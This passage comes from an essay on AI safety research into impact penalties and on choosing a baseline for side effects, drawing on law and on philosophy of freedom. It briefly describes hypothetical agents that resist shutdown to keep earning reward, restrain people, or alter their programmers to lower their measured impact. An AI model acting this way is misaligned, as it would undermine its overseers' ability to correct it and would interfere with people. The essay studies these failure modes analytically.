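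*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives three objections to this remedy. A reward large enough to stop the agent undoing its task may also be large enough to make it ignore harm that comes with the finished state. Many tasks have no distinct finished state, and the agent earns rewards at various points during them. An agent that keeps earning rewards after it finishes its task also has a reason to resist being switched off. The paper calls offsetting "still an unsolved problem" and says that it requires a new baseline.

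The effects that make a task worthwhile may also be too numerous to list. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, gave the example of an AI system that finds a cure for cancer. The patients live longer and do all sorts of things with the extra years. In the inaction baseline they are dead, so everything they do after the cure is a deviation that incurs a penalty. Krakovna suggested resetting the baseline whenever the agent completes a task or part of one, so that the cured patients become the new default. She called this "a bit hacky" and said she had no good answer.

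Lindner and colleagues propose using a diagram of causes and effects instead. Someone first marks the goal of the task on the diagram. The agent must not undo anything the goal causes, but it may undo the other effects of its actions. This gives the right answer for both examples. The vase stays whole because the agent took it off the belt, so the agent must not break it. Being at the shop does not cause the wind to blow through the house, so the agent may close the door.

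But a goal can also have effects that nobody wants. In another of Filan's examples, an agent sets up a nuclear power station that causes pollution, and people want the agent to clean it up. If the goal is a working power station and the pollution comes from running it, the pollution is an effect of the goal, so under the proposed rule the agent should leave it alone. The diagram can show that the station produces both electricity and pollution, but someone still has to specify that the station's purpose is to produce electricity.

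The managers of the forty-year programme would need the same information. They might build gravel roads for their lorries and canals for irrigation. When the work is over, an instruction to undo whatever was only a means would require them to dig up the roads and keep the canals. But by then, children in the nearby villages may be using the roads to walk to school, so the roads' original purpose doesn't settle whether they should still be removed. Naiff and Goel make a related complaint that, under the inaction baseline, an agent may reverse its earlier actions as far as possible without considering the harm that the reversal does.

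### A visitor who might break the vase

Chance events cause another difficulty. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent is in a room with a vase, and its default is to do nothing. A person walks in and has a 10% chance of knocking the vase over. The agent should not restrain the person to save the vase, and it should not break the vase itself if the person leaves it intact.

Comparing the agent's world with the average of what might have happened gives the agent the wrong incentives. If *γ* is 1 and we consider only the state in which the vase is whole, that state's reachability under inaction, averaged over all the possible visits, is 0.9. If the person is about to knock the vase over and the agent lets it happen, the reachability falls to 0, which is 0.9 below the average, so the agent has an incentive to interfere even though it did nothing wrong. An agent that restrained every clumsy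 visitor and then broke the vase itself on a tenth of all visits would match the average exactly.

The right comparison is with what would have happened on this particular visit. If the person would have broken the vase, the baseline contains a broken vase, and the agent gets no penalty for letting it break. If the vase would have survived, the agent gets the full penalty for breaking it. In a simulation, researchers can make this comparison by running the episode twice with the same random numbers, once with the agent acting and once without. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator, since nobody can replay a real visit.

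Lindner and colleagues raise the opposite worry, using an idea from a 2017 paper by Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. In a chaotic world, almost anything the agent does will change the weather, so its world will soon differ greatly from any single alternative history. A strong penalty would then stop the agent from moving, and a weak one might fail to prevent real harm. They suggest comparing the probability of each state given the agent's actions with its probability given the default, averaged over all disturbances from other sources. This resembles the way Shiller compares possible futures, and the agent would not incur a penalty for changing the date of every storm. But it would also bring back the averaging that led to the wrong answer about the visitor. Lindner and colleagues knew of no one who had put the idea into practice.

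It seems best to hold some chance events fixed and average over others. The overseers might average over the weather but hold fixed what people would have decided to do, because they don't want the programme to override those decisions. They would base this choice on what they think counts as interference, since no probability calculation could determine it.

Recent work on harm has produced a similar disagreement. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an action that does better on average than an alternative, and defines its *harm rate* as the probability that an individual would have done better under the alternative. This rate can be high even though the action improves the average. But comparing options case by case can rank them in a circle. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show this with three tuberculosis treatments, where B is less harmful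 than A and C is less harmful than B, yet C is more harmful than A.

The same thing can happen with plans for a marsh. Suppose a wet, a normal and a dry decade are equally likely, and three plans would leave these numbers of breeding heron pairs.

| | Wet | Normal | Dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Plan B | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Plan C | 20 | 10 | 30 |

Plan A leaves fewer herons than plan B in two decades out of three. Plan B does worse than plan C just as often, and plan C does worse than plan A just as often. Overseers who kept switching to the plan that usually does less harm would never stop. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing expected utility, the average value of the outcomes, which can never rank plans in a circle. If each pair of herons counts equally, the three plans tie at an average of 20.

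The overseers could also avoid the circle by comparing every plan with one fixed baseline, which would give each plan a single score. But the ranking could depend on the baseline. If doing nothing left the same numbers as plan C, plan A would do worse than the baseline in one case out of three and plan B in two. If doing nothing left the same numbers as plan A, plan B would do worse than the baseline in only one.

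### Baselines since 2025

Researchers have not agreed on a replacement for the stepwise baseline, and some still use it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because it penalizes the agent only once for each action and never for doing nothing. Despite these advantages, an agent with this baseline would still have no reason to close the door. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) leaves the choice of baseline open, measuring the harm of a decision against a default decision that the user of the definition has to supply.

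*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly used testing to address unwanted changes made by agents built on language models. One test replaces the agent's real tools with simulated ones, so that researchers can find risky actions without causing damage.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a way to put a price on what AI agents do. Under its definition, an action has a side effect if it changes at least one listed part of the outside world, compared with doing nothing, and the agent cannot undo the change freely and at once, within limits on time and cost set by a contract. The contract also specifies which differences count and who must be able to reverse them.

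To set the charge, the contract names a *safe default* for each action, which is the available action that serves the same intent while committing the agent to as little as possible in the outside world. For an agent about to send an invoice, the default might be to save a draft. The contract fixes the default in advance, so an operator cannot see the charge first and then pick the default that makes it lowest. The overseers could easily do the same by writing down their baseline before the digging starts. Requiring the "same intent" also supplies the information that was missing in the door example, though somebody still has to say what the intent is.

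Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, return to the simplest baseline, a world in which nobody deploys the agent. They compare how good the outcomes are by human standards, rather than which states the agent can reach. The *baseline value* is the expected value of what would happen without the agent. An agent that breaks a vase can fall below this value without causing a catastrophe, so they add a second reference point. The *orthogonal value* is the expected value of a very simple random course of events that is unrelated to what people want. It is typically much lower, because people have long shaped the world to suit their needs. The further an agent's performance falls from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value, the more catastrophic it is. Marklund and colleagues interpret this as how much the agent undoes the benefits of human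 activity.

This gives the overseers a scale for the size of a loss, which none of the three original baselines does by itself. But the scale requires a function that scores outcomes by human preferences, even if its designer is unsure what that function is. It also averages over possible outcomes. Suppose the baseline value is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0. A programme with a 99% chance of reaching 102 and a 1% chance of ending at 0 has an expected value of 100.98. It would count as a slight improvement on doing nothing, even though the 1% chance is the reason the overseers wanted to be able to undo it.

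## What is the default when the world is changing anyway?

Comparing a plan with inaction requires knowing what inaction would be. This was easy in the grid worlds, because doing nothing was one of the agent's moves and a simulator showed what followed from it. The overseers of the forty-year programme have no such move, because the marsh silts up, farmers sell land and rival firms put in bids while they wait. Nobody can observe the country as it would be without the programme, so someone has to construct a description of it, and there is more than one way to do that.

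### When stopping is dangerous

Doing nothing is not a safe default for a system that already controls something, though it may be for a cleaning robot. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, which will probably crash if the agent stops acting. The problem is worst for the stepwise baseline, which compares each turn of the wheel with letting go of it. Setting the baseline at the agent's first moment doesn't always help, because the car was already moving if the agent took over from a human driver.

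A crash is a very low standard. If the penalty counts only losses, the car can wreck anything the crash would have wrecked without losing points. If the penalty counts every change, the car loses points for staying on the road, because that differs from crashing.

The forty-year programme would have the same problem. Suppose that by year fifteen the AI system runs the pumps that keep a dozen villages dry. If it stopped then, all twelve would flood, so a proposal to flood six would look like an improvement on the default.

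Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing inaction with a policy that experts know to be safe, but they warn that designing one takes time and isn't always feasible, and they regard the problem as open. For the car, the policy might be to slow down and pull over. For the programme, it might be to hand the pumps to human engineers over six months. Both are sensible, but the experts can call the handover safe only because they have already decided that keeping the villages dry matters more than the reeds that would grow if the pumps stopped.

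### An AI that nobody switched on

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) chose a different default, the world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. To give that world a definite meaning, they imagine that the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Because the signal could fail, the AI can estimate how the future would go if it did, and the AI loses points for making the future very different from that.

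Switching on an AI can change the world even if the AI then does nothing, because people who know it is running may sell shares, draft laws or wait for its advice. Armstrong and Levinstein propose to remove this effect by sealing the AI in a box, so that nobody outside can see whether it is active. Only the AI's decisions, and not its mere existence, would then have visible effects. This might work for an AI that recommends shares, but nobody could hide a programme that rebuilds a country's rivers.

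Fifteen years into the programme, the default could be what would have happened if nobody had switched the AI on, or what would happen if the AI stopped now. Under the first, the country has its old farms and power stations, or whatever would have replaced them, while under the second it has canals and pumps that no human has learned to run. Filling in half the canals would undo part of the programme relative to the first default, but would be a new intervention relative to the second.

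Even blocking the signal that starts the AI may not produce a world without it. Armstrong and Levinstein observe in a footnote that designers whose machine failed to start would probably just try again, and the AI would then be running a few minutes later. They think technical methods could make the AI ignore such attempts. But then its default is a future that nobody expects, in which a team builds an expensive machine and gives up after one failed start.

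### What other people would do instead

Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, describes another problem, which it credits to Armstrong. Two AI systems receive the same task and normally share the work, but if either does nothing, the other does all of it. Each can correctly reason that its own inaction would change almost nothing, so each counts its own impact as close to zero, even if together they drain every marsh in the country.

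Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, and admit that this is a patch for one problem and not a general solution. Under this approach, the contractors would compare the drained marsh with a world in which neither drains it, although both know that world would not have come about.

Philosophers of causation have a more careful way to get the same result. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, apply it to a case in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. He would have died without the heart attack too, so simply comparing the two outcomes implies that it did him no harm. Their method removes the heart attack but holds some other facts fixed, including that the cannonball did not kill him. Batman then lives, so the heart attack caused his death. Similarly, if we hold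 fixed that the rival contractor did not drain the marsh, the marsh survives without the first contractor, who is therefore responsible for the loss.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, object that under this method, people can count as causing harm when they could have made no difference. For example, a soldier is drowning, and an officer on the bank could swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's decision counts as harming a man who would have died either way. Richens and colleagues sometimes hold other people's responses fixed too, but they let whoever is asking about the harm choose which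 ones.

The default can also give an AI a reason to control how people respond. Arbital describes a hypothetical system that alters its programmers so that they keep behaving exactly as they would have if it had done nothing, because this would lower its measured impact on the world.

### Apricots for breakfast

Even if nobody responds deliberately, chaos makes the world with the plan differ from the world without it in countless details. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He votes for Alice instead of Bob, partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins by that one vote. The effect is large, but they don't think it should count as high impact, since many other trivial things could have swung an election that close.

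"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" compares what the AI could have predicted in advance. One of its proposals describes the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. For each combination of values, the AI estimates the probability with itself switched on and with itself switched off, and the penalty is the largest gap between the two estimates. Suppose the AI serves a voter apricots for breakfast, which raises the voter's chance of choosing Alice by ten percentage points, and there is one chance in a thousand that a single vote decides the election. The breakfast then changes Alice's chance of winning by only 1 in 10,000, so the AI can serve it with little penalty.

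The result depends on how well the AI predicts. If it could foresee every vote, the same apricots would take Alice's chance of winning from 0 to 1. Lindner and colleagues note that an AI that predicts better therefore has a stronger incentive not to act at all. They advise against weakening its predictions, because the AI needs them to avoid doing damage.

Arbital describes the opposite danger. If every action already changes the path of every air molecule, and the penalty is at its maximum whatever the AI does, then steering a hurricane adds no further penalty. Counting only foreseeable effects would solve this, since the effects of deliberately steering a hurricane are foreseeable. But according to Arbital, such a rule might permit releasing poison as long as nobody knows whom it will hurt. Whether it does depends on the coarse-graining. The poison counts if the AI tracks the number of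 people who fall ill, but if it tracks only the health of each named person, the change in any one person's risk may be too small to register.

The default for the marsh therefore has to be a forecast of a few chosen quantities, such as how many hectares will probably be left in ten years, rather than one exact alternative history.

### A hundred hectares

Suppose the marsh covers 100 hectares and loses 4 for good every year as it dries out. A plan would build a dam that takes 20 hectares at once but stops all further loss. After *t* years, up to year 25, the marsh has 100 − 4*t* hectares without the plan and 80 with it, so the plan's advantage over inaction is 4*t* − 20 hectares.

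| Year | Hectares without the plan | Hectares with the plan | Plan compared with the starting state | Plan compared with inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | −20 | −20 |
| 3 | 88 | 80 | −20 | −8 |
| 5 | 80 | 80 | −20 | 0 |
| 10 | 60 | 80 | −20 | +20 |
| 25 | 0 | 80 | −20 | +80 |

The plan is always 20 hectares worse than the starting state, but it is worse than inaction only before year 5 and better afterwards. If each hectare is an option, such as a place to cut reeds, the plan closes options compared with the starting state. Compared with inaction, it closes them for five years and then keeps them open. Two officials could therefore agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about whether the plan closes options, because they are comparing it with different things.

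They could also disagree about how to use the second comparison. Someone who adds up the hectares available each year, instead of looking at one date, will find that the plan only catches up in year 10, when its advantage in the second five years has made up for its shortfall in the first five.

These figures treat all hectares as interchangeable, but relative reachability does not, because it counts losses and ignores gains. Suppose the marsh dries out from the east. If the dam takes the eastern 20 hectares, a measure of this kind records no loss from year 5 on, because they would all have dried out by then anyway. If the dam takes the western 20, which would have stayed intact until year 20, the measure still records a loss of 20 hectares in year 15, although the plan has saved 60 others by then.

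The default also depends on how other people would respond. If the villagers would repair an old sluice after three years and stop the drying, the marsh would settle at 88 hectares without the plan. The plan would then permanently leave the marsh 8 hectares smaller than that.

### Writing the default down

Since the answer depends on the baseline and the date, anyone who claims that a plan is reversible can at least state both. Climate researchers have done this in some detail. *Emit now, mitigate later?* (Schwinger, Asaadi and colleagues, 2022) defines reversibility by comparing a simulation in which emissions overshoot with one in which they don't. It identifies three rival reference states in earlier work. Some researchers compared the climate with its state at a given concentration of carbon dioxide, usually the pre-industrial one, some with its state at a given temperature, and others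 with its state after the same cumulative emissions.

Schwinger and colleagues chose cumulative emissions as the basis for comparison. In their reference run, people emit 1,500 billion tonnes of carbon over a century and then stop. In six other scenarios, people emit 250, 500 or 1,000 billion tonnes more and then remove the excess, either immediately or after a hundred years. A variable counts as reversible if its average over the last eleven years of the 400-year simulation differs from the reference run's by no more than one standard deviation of that run's year-to-year fluctuations.

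The reference run ends 1.70 °C warmer than the pre-industrial climate, and its fluctuations give a range of 1.54 to 1.86 °C. Five of the six overshoots end inside that range. The sixth, the largest overshoot with the long pause, ends at 1.96 °C, so its warming counts as irreversible. The loss of carbon from permafrost (ground that stays frozen) is irreversible in all but one scenario. These results come from a single climate model that warms relatively little in response to carbon dioxide, and Schwinger and colleagues expect it to show more reversibility than most models.

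Basing the tolerance on natural variability gives some odd results. The concentration of carbon dioxide fluctuates by only about 1 part per million in the model, so it counts as irreversible in four of the six overshoots. In all four, the air ends up with about 3 to 7 parts per million less carbon dioxide than in the reference run. Even the largest gap would change the temperature by only about 0.06 °C. Yet an overshoot that ends 0.1 °C warmer than the reference run passes the test for temperature.

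The choice of reference matters even more. Measured against the pre-industrial climate, warming would count as irreversible in every run, including the one without an overshoot. Comparing only the final years also leaves out whatever people suffer during the overshoot, which Schwinger and colleagues suggest may be the main problem with emitting now and cleaning up later. But they state their baseline, tolerance and date, so a reader who would have chosen differently can see what to change.

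United States law is less exact. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Under the current text, which PolicyRisk's *The Public Health and Welfare* reproduces, an agency must study a reasonable range of alternatives. If one of them is a "no action alternative", the agency must also analyse any environmental damage that would follow from not going ahead. An agency considering the dam would have to report that the marsh is losing 4 hectares a year. The agency must also list "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of Federal resources".

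Congress introduced both wordings in 2023. The older version, preserved in GovInfo's *The Public Health and Welfare*, mentioned only "alternatives to the proposed action" and covered irreversible commitments of "resources" without specifying whose. The new wording, read literally, might exclude a farmer's marsh. The clause on alternatives also doesn't specify whether "no action" means continuing present management or stopping it.

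NEPA is a procedural law, so an agency may describe an irreversible loss and still approve the project that would cause it. In December 2025 the House of Representatives voted 221 to 196 to pass the SPEED Act, which would change NEPA further (AP, *House Passes Bill Speeding Permitting Review for Energy and Infrastructure*, 2025). *House Committee Advances SPEED Act* (Morales, 2025) describes the version a committee had approved a month earlier, which would let agencies consider only effects that a project proximately causes. This might exclude much of what other people do in response to the project.

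A broader Senate bill followed on 30 September 2026. According to National Law Review's *Senate Permitting Bill Would Reshape Environmental Permitting And Reviews* (2026), agencies would consider only alternatives that met the project sponsor's goals, except for "no action", which would be exempt from this condition. Congress had not enacted the bill by mid-October 2026, and the Senate planned a procedural vote for 9 November.

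### Defaults as norms

The law requires agencies to consider the option of taking no action, but someone still has to decide what counts as no action. Researchers trying to define harm have faced the same problem, and several conclude that a default partly reflects what people are entitled to expect.

Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action as the amount by which a person would have been better off, on average, under a chosen *default action*, counting only the cases in which they would have been better off. In their main example, half of all patients with a certain disease die if nobody treats them. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so the survival rate is the same. If the default action is no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody, but Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of the 20% it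 kills would have survived without it.

The same action can do different amounts of harm under different defaults. Suppose a patient gets no treatment and dies. If a doctor whose guidelines required treatment 1 failed to give it, the natural default is treatment 1, and the failure did harm. On the figures above, without treatment, three in ten patients die who would have lived with treatment 1. If a passer-by with no duty of care did nothing, the natural default is no treatment, and the passer-by did no harm. Richens and colleagues say that no single default suits every situation, and that whoever asks about the harm has to supply one.

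Beckers and colleagues instead use a *default utility*, a level of well-being. An event harms someone if it makes them worse off than some alternative would have and leaves them below that level. In one of their examples, Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but he had no reason to expect them, so Batman hasn't harmed him. If Robin had been Batman's caddy for years and received new clubs every season, keeping them would have harmed him. Similarly, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. The causes and effects are identical in both places, and Beckers and colleagues suppose that the utilities are too. They offer no general recipe for choosing the default, and they consider it an advantage that their definition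 shows where reasonable people disagree.

The two groups disagree about a doctor who follows the guidelines and gives a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. Beckers and colleagues argue that if following the guidelines is the default action, the definition from Richens and colleagues implies that the doctor did no harm, which seems plainly wrong. Richens and colleagues reply that someone asking whether the drug did harm has a different default in mind, namely giving no drug. Both groups still rely on judgement to pick the default.

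For the marsh, the norm might be a duty to maintain the sluice. If the landowner has promised the villagers to keep all 100 hectares wet, they can fairly compare the plan with 100 hectares, however much would have stayed wet without it. If nobody owes them anything, they have less reason to complain about a plan that leaves them 80 hectares when they would otherwise have had none.

### How far a forecast can go

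A hydrologist might reply that the overseers don't need norms, because they can forecast from present trends. The marsh has lost 4 hectares a year for a decade and nothing suggests that this will change, so the default is 96 hectares next year and 92 the year after. Other people can check this forecast, and it doesn't depend on what anyone deserves. This reply seems right when the trend is a natural process that nobody can alter, such as a river slowly changing its course. Calling the baseline a norm would then be misleading, even though somebody still chose hectares as the measure.

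The reply works less well when the people proposing the plan are causing part of the trend. Suppose the company proposing the dam also pumps water from under the marsh, and its pumps cause 3 of the 4 hectares lost each year. With the pumps running, the dam would have saved as many hectares as it destroyed by year 5. With the pumps off, the marsh would lose only 1 hectare a year, and the dam would not reach that point until year 20. The hydrologist can forecast both futures equally well, but which one counts as "no action" depends on whether the company has a right to keep pumping. If we ignored that question, any polluter could claim to benefit a river by halving its usual discharge.

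Forecasting also can't determine what the overseers themselves would do. If they reject the dam, they could repair the sluice, and the marsh would lose nothing. An outsider might predict from their record that they won't, but the overseers can't treat their own neglect as fixed while they are deciding whether to continue it. They have to decide what else they are willing to do before they can know what happens without the dam.

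A company that knows the overseers will use the trend can also change it in advance. If it doubled its pumping for a few years before applying, the marsh would shrink by 7 hectares a year instead of 4, and the dam would reach its break-even point before the end of year 3.

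## Can keeping options open be stated without ranking the options?

The overseers might decide that reversibility is the wrong thing to ask for. They wanted the option of restoring the old marsh only so that they could change their minds, and for that they need a choice of futures, which need not include the past. Suppose they could undo one plan completely, but the only states they could ever choose for the country were the original one and the finished programme. They could not undo a second plan, but it would leave them ten quite different futures for the country to choose from. People who don't know what they will want in forty years might sensibly choose the second plan.

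The rule might then become "accept the plan only if it keeps enough options open". Relative reachability is a rule of this kind. It averages the loss of access across all states, and its formula contains no information about what people care about. The overseers would still need to agree on a baseline, and then to say how much choice a set of options contains without judging which options are good.

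### Three axioms that lead to counting

Economists call the set of things a person can choose from an *opportunity set*. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) asked when one such set offers more freedom of choice than another. Their paper, *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, uses three axioms, which van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, explains in words:

1. Any two sets with one option each offer the same freedom, because neither offers a real choice.
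2. A set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. If an option belongs to neither of two sets, adding it to both does not change which set offers more.

None of these depends on how good the options are, but together they imply that one set offers at least as much freedom as another exactly when it contains at least as many options.

The proof starts with four options *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. {*a*} and {*c*} tie by the first axiom, so {*a*, *b*} and {*b*, *c*} tie by the third. {*b*} and {*d*} also tie, and adding *c* to both shows that {*b*, *c*} and {*c*, *d*} tie. So {*a*, *b*} ties with {*c*, *d*}, and repeating the argument shows that all sets of the same size tie. {*a*, *b*} ranks above {*b*} by the second axiom, so {*a*, *b*, *c*} ranks above {*b*, *c*}, and likewise for larger sets.

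Pattanaik and Xu called counting a "naive" principle and, according to van Hees, regarded their result as a sort of impossibility theorem, showing that at least one of the axioms must be rejected. In their example, the first axiom implies that someone who can travel only by train and someone who can travel only in a blue car are equally free. If each is also given a red car, the third axiom implies that they are still equally free, although one can now choose between a train and a car while the other can choose only the color of the car. Pattanaik and Xu blamed the third axiom because it takes no account of whether a new option resembles the existing ones.

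### Orchards and libraries

A penalty on lost options has the same fault. Suppose the programme leaves a village with a plot of land that could end up in any of ten states. Four contain an orchard, six contain a library, and none contains both. Action X would poison the soil, ruling out the four orchard states. Action Y would leave the ground too weak for a building, ruling out the six library states. If delay does not matter and the villagers could reach all ten states in the baseline, relative reachability gives X a loss of 0.4 and Y a loss of 0.6, so Y counts as worse.

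Now suppose the list distinguishes orchards with white, pink and red blossom. Each orchard state becomes three, so the list has 18 states. X forecloses 12 and Y forecloses 6, which makes the losses 0.67 and 0.33. X now counts as twice as bad as Y, although the soil, the trees and the villagers' abilities have not changed.

Two colours would have been enough to raise the share of states that X forecloses above one half. If each orchard state comes in *k* versions, that share is 4*k* ÷ (4*k* + 6), which exceeds one half when *k* is greater than 1.5 and approaches 1 as *k* grows. A librarian could bring the losses back to 0.4 and 0.6 by listing three shelf arrangements for each library state. Taking the list of states from science would not settle the dispute, because a tree's blossom colour is stable and easy to predict from one spring to the next.

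The obvious remedy is to give each coloured state a third of the weight, which is right only if nobody minds which colour the trees are. In a village that depends on visitors to its pink blossom, a third would be too low for the pink state. Krakovna and colleagues observe that people often value access to some states much more than access to others, so they suggest weighting each state in the relative reachability sum, and perhaps learning the weights from human feedback.

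Weights are hard to avoid even in a theory that doesn't start with them. *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, describes a theorem by Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy about people who share scarce options, so that giving an option to one person may mean taking it from another. The theorem assumes that everyone ranks opportunity sets in the same way, that an extra option always adds freedom, and that merely passing options around cannot give everybody more freedom. Under these assumptions, one can give each option a weight so that one set offers at least as much freedom as another exactly when its total weight is at least as large. Equal weights give Pattanaik and Xu's count. The theorem proves that suitable weights exist but doesn't determine them.

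### Control over the future

Another measure, *empowerment*, does not require a list of lost states. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in 2005 to measure how much control an agent has over its surroundings. It is the highest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and the future state, which is the most that someone could learn about the outcome, in bits, from knowing what the agent did. Unreliable control counts for less, because knowing an action reveals less about the outcome if the action works only some of the time.

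In a world without chance, an agent that can bring about any of *n* states has an empowerment of log₂ *n* bits. The villagers start with log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. X would leave them with 2.58 bits and Y with 2. If the three blossom colours are counted separately, they start with 4.17 bits, and X would leave them with 2.58 but Y with 3.58, so the ranking flips as it did before.

Empowerment also misses changes that replace some options with an equal number of others. Suppose a company poisons the soil and then builds a car park, which the villagers can lay out in four ways. They lose four orchard states and gain four car-park states, so their empowerment is still 3.32 bits. Krakovna and colleagues make the same objection with the sushi on the conveyor belt. If the agent replaced the dish with a vase, its empowerment could stay the same, and a penalty on lost empowerment would miss the change.

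Relative reachability does count this loss, because it ignores gains. Of the 14 states now on the list, the villagers have lost access to four, for a penalty of 0.29. But the penalty would also be 0.29 if each lost state had contained a rubbish tip and each new one a clinic. Both exchanges are harmless under empowerment and equally damaging under relative reachability, so neither measure distinguishes a good exchange from a bad one.

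Krakovna and colleagues say that maximising empowerment would also encourage the interference seen in the sushi restaurant, and that it is unclear how to prevent this. It also matters whose control is measured, because an AI system that ran every pump in the country would have a great deal of empowerment. This is one reason some researchers try to measure human power instead.

### Counting similar options for less

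Van Hees sorts the replies to Pattanaik and Xu into two kinds. Some economists bring in people's preferences, while others leave preferences out and consider how similar the options are. If similarity can be measured neutrally, the overseers might still get a neutral measure of choice.

The simplest repair, which Pattanaik and Xu themselves proposed in 2000, counts similar options as one. The two cars then count as a single option, so a train and a red car offer more freedom than two cars. However, this approach treats any two options as either similar or not, with no degrees in between, so a blue train and a red bus offer as much freedom as a blue train and a glass of red wine.

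Other proposals place the options in a space and measure how far they spread. Marlies Ahlert uses the size of the region the options enclose, and Rosenbaum uses the greatest distance between any two of them. Van Hees tests both measures on political opinions arranged from left to right. A law that permits only the two most extreme opinions scores the same as one that also permits everything in between, and higher than one that permits every opinion except those on the extreme right.

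Van Hees then tries rewriting the third axiom so that the effect of a new option depends on its distance from the options already in the set. If two sets rank equally, the one farther from the new option should rank higher once both have gained it. If one set already ranks higher, it should still do so when both gain an option that is at least as far from it as from the other. This leads to a contradiction, although it sounds reasonable. Suppose the options are holidays in Greece lasting one, two, three or four weeks, and the distance from an option to a set is the distance to the set's nearest member.

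- {1} and {4} tie. The three-week holiday is farther from {1}, so adding it puts {1, 3} ahead of {3, 4}. The two-week holiday is one week away from both of these sets, so adding it puts {1, 2, 3} ahead of {2, 3, 4}.
- {1} and {4} tie. The two-week holiday is farther from {4}, so adding it puts {2, 4} ahead of {1, 2}. The three-week holiday is one week away from both, so adding it puts {2, 3, 4} ahead of {1, 2, 3}.

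Adding the same two holidays in a different order reverses the result. Using the farthest member instead of the nearest also fails, and every distance measure that van Hees examined led to some kind of impossibility.

A more successful approach comes from Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, who ask what it means to value biodiversity. They define the diversity of a set as the sum of the values of all the attributes that at least one member possesses. An attribute counts once, however many members share it. For the transport example, suppose that the attributes are being a train, being a car, being red and being blue, and that the train is unpainted. The train and the red car together score

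train + car + red

and the two cars score

car + red + blue.

The first pair is therefore more diverse exactly when having a train is worth more than having something blue. Nearly everyone would agree that a train is worth more, but the formula ranks the first pair higher only after they supply those values. If every attribute is worth the same, the two pairs tie, as they do under plain counting.

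This also repairs the orchard example, as long as the weights on the colours are small. Distinguishing white, pink and red then adds only a little to the loss from X, instead of tripling the number of lost options. Choosing the weights still involves a value judgement, even when they are based on measurements. A biologist can measure how far apart two species are on the evolutionary tree, but conservationists who weight species by ancestry have decided that ancestry is the kind of difference worth preserving. Those who care about what a species does in its ecosystem would use other weights.

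### Traffic lights and religion

Political philosophers have had much the same argument about liberty. In *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1979), Charles Taylor argued against the idea that a country is freer if it restricts fewer acts. He compared Britain with communist Albania, which had abolished religion but presumably had far fewer traffic lights. Traffic lights stop most Londoners every day, while only a minority worship in public, usually once a week. If we only count restricted acts, Albania might be the freer country. Taylor thought this was absurd, because people judge a restriction by the importance of what it prevents.

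Ian Carter defended a value-free measure in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). He distinguished the specific value of a freedom, such as the value of being free to worship, from the non-specific value of simply having freedom. The overseers have good reason to care about non-specific value. They want options because they do not know which will turn out to be valuable, and if they weighted each option by today's opinion of it, they would give too little weight to discoveries nobody expects. A government that wants to stay neutral between believers and unbelievers also needs a value-free way to compare their liberties.

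On Carter's account, a person's freedom depends on how many of the conceivable combinations of actions other people leave open, with actions measured by their physical extent rather than by the number of names for them. This blocks the trick with the blossom, because describing an orchard in three colours does not make it larger. It also suggests an answer to Taylor, since Britain could come out freer without anyone giving extra weight to worship. A red light holds a driver up for a minute and leaves almost every longer plan intact, but a state that suppresses religion has to close buildings, forbid gatherings and seize books, which rules out an enormous number of combinations.

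Ian Carter argued that his measure of freedom could accommodate the judgement that varied freedoms matter more than similar ones without appealing to values. *Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity* argues that his account cannot explain why variety seems to matter, because variety depends on whether options are significantly different, and significance seems to be a matter of value.

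Carter's measure gives the expected answer about religion because suppressing religion takes a lot of physical interference. It doesn't give the expected answer when something important takes up little space. Closing a desert to walkers might prevent more movement than abolishing the secret ballot, and a twenty-hectare orchard takes up more space than a reading room. Van Hees agrees with Carter that one can define how much freedom a person has without mentioning preferences, but he thinks the value of that freedom depends partly on preferences. This seems right, but the overseers still have the harder problem of deciding which losses of freedom should stop a plan.

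One could reply that having a choice is good in itself, whatever the options are worth. Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, argues that anyone who holds this view should accept five conditions, and he derives a paradox from the view. Even the first condition refers to preferences, since it says that a set of options offers freedom of some intrinsic value if rational people may differ about which option they most prefer.

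### What it is worth to wait

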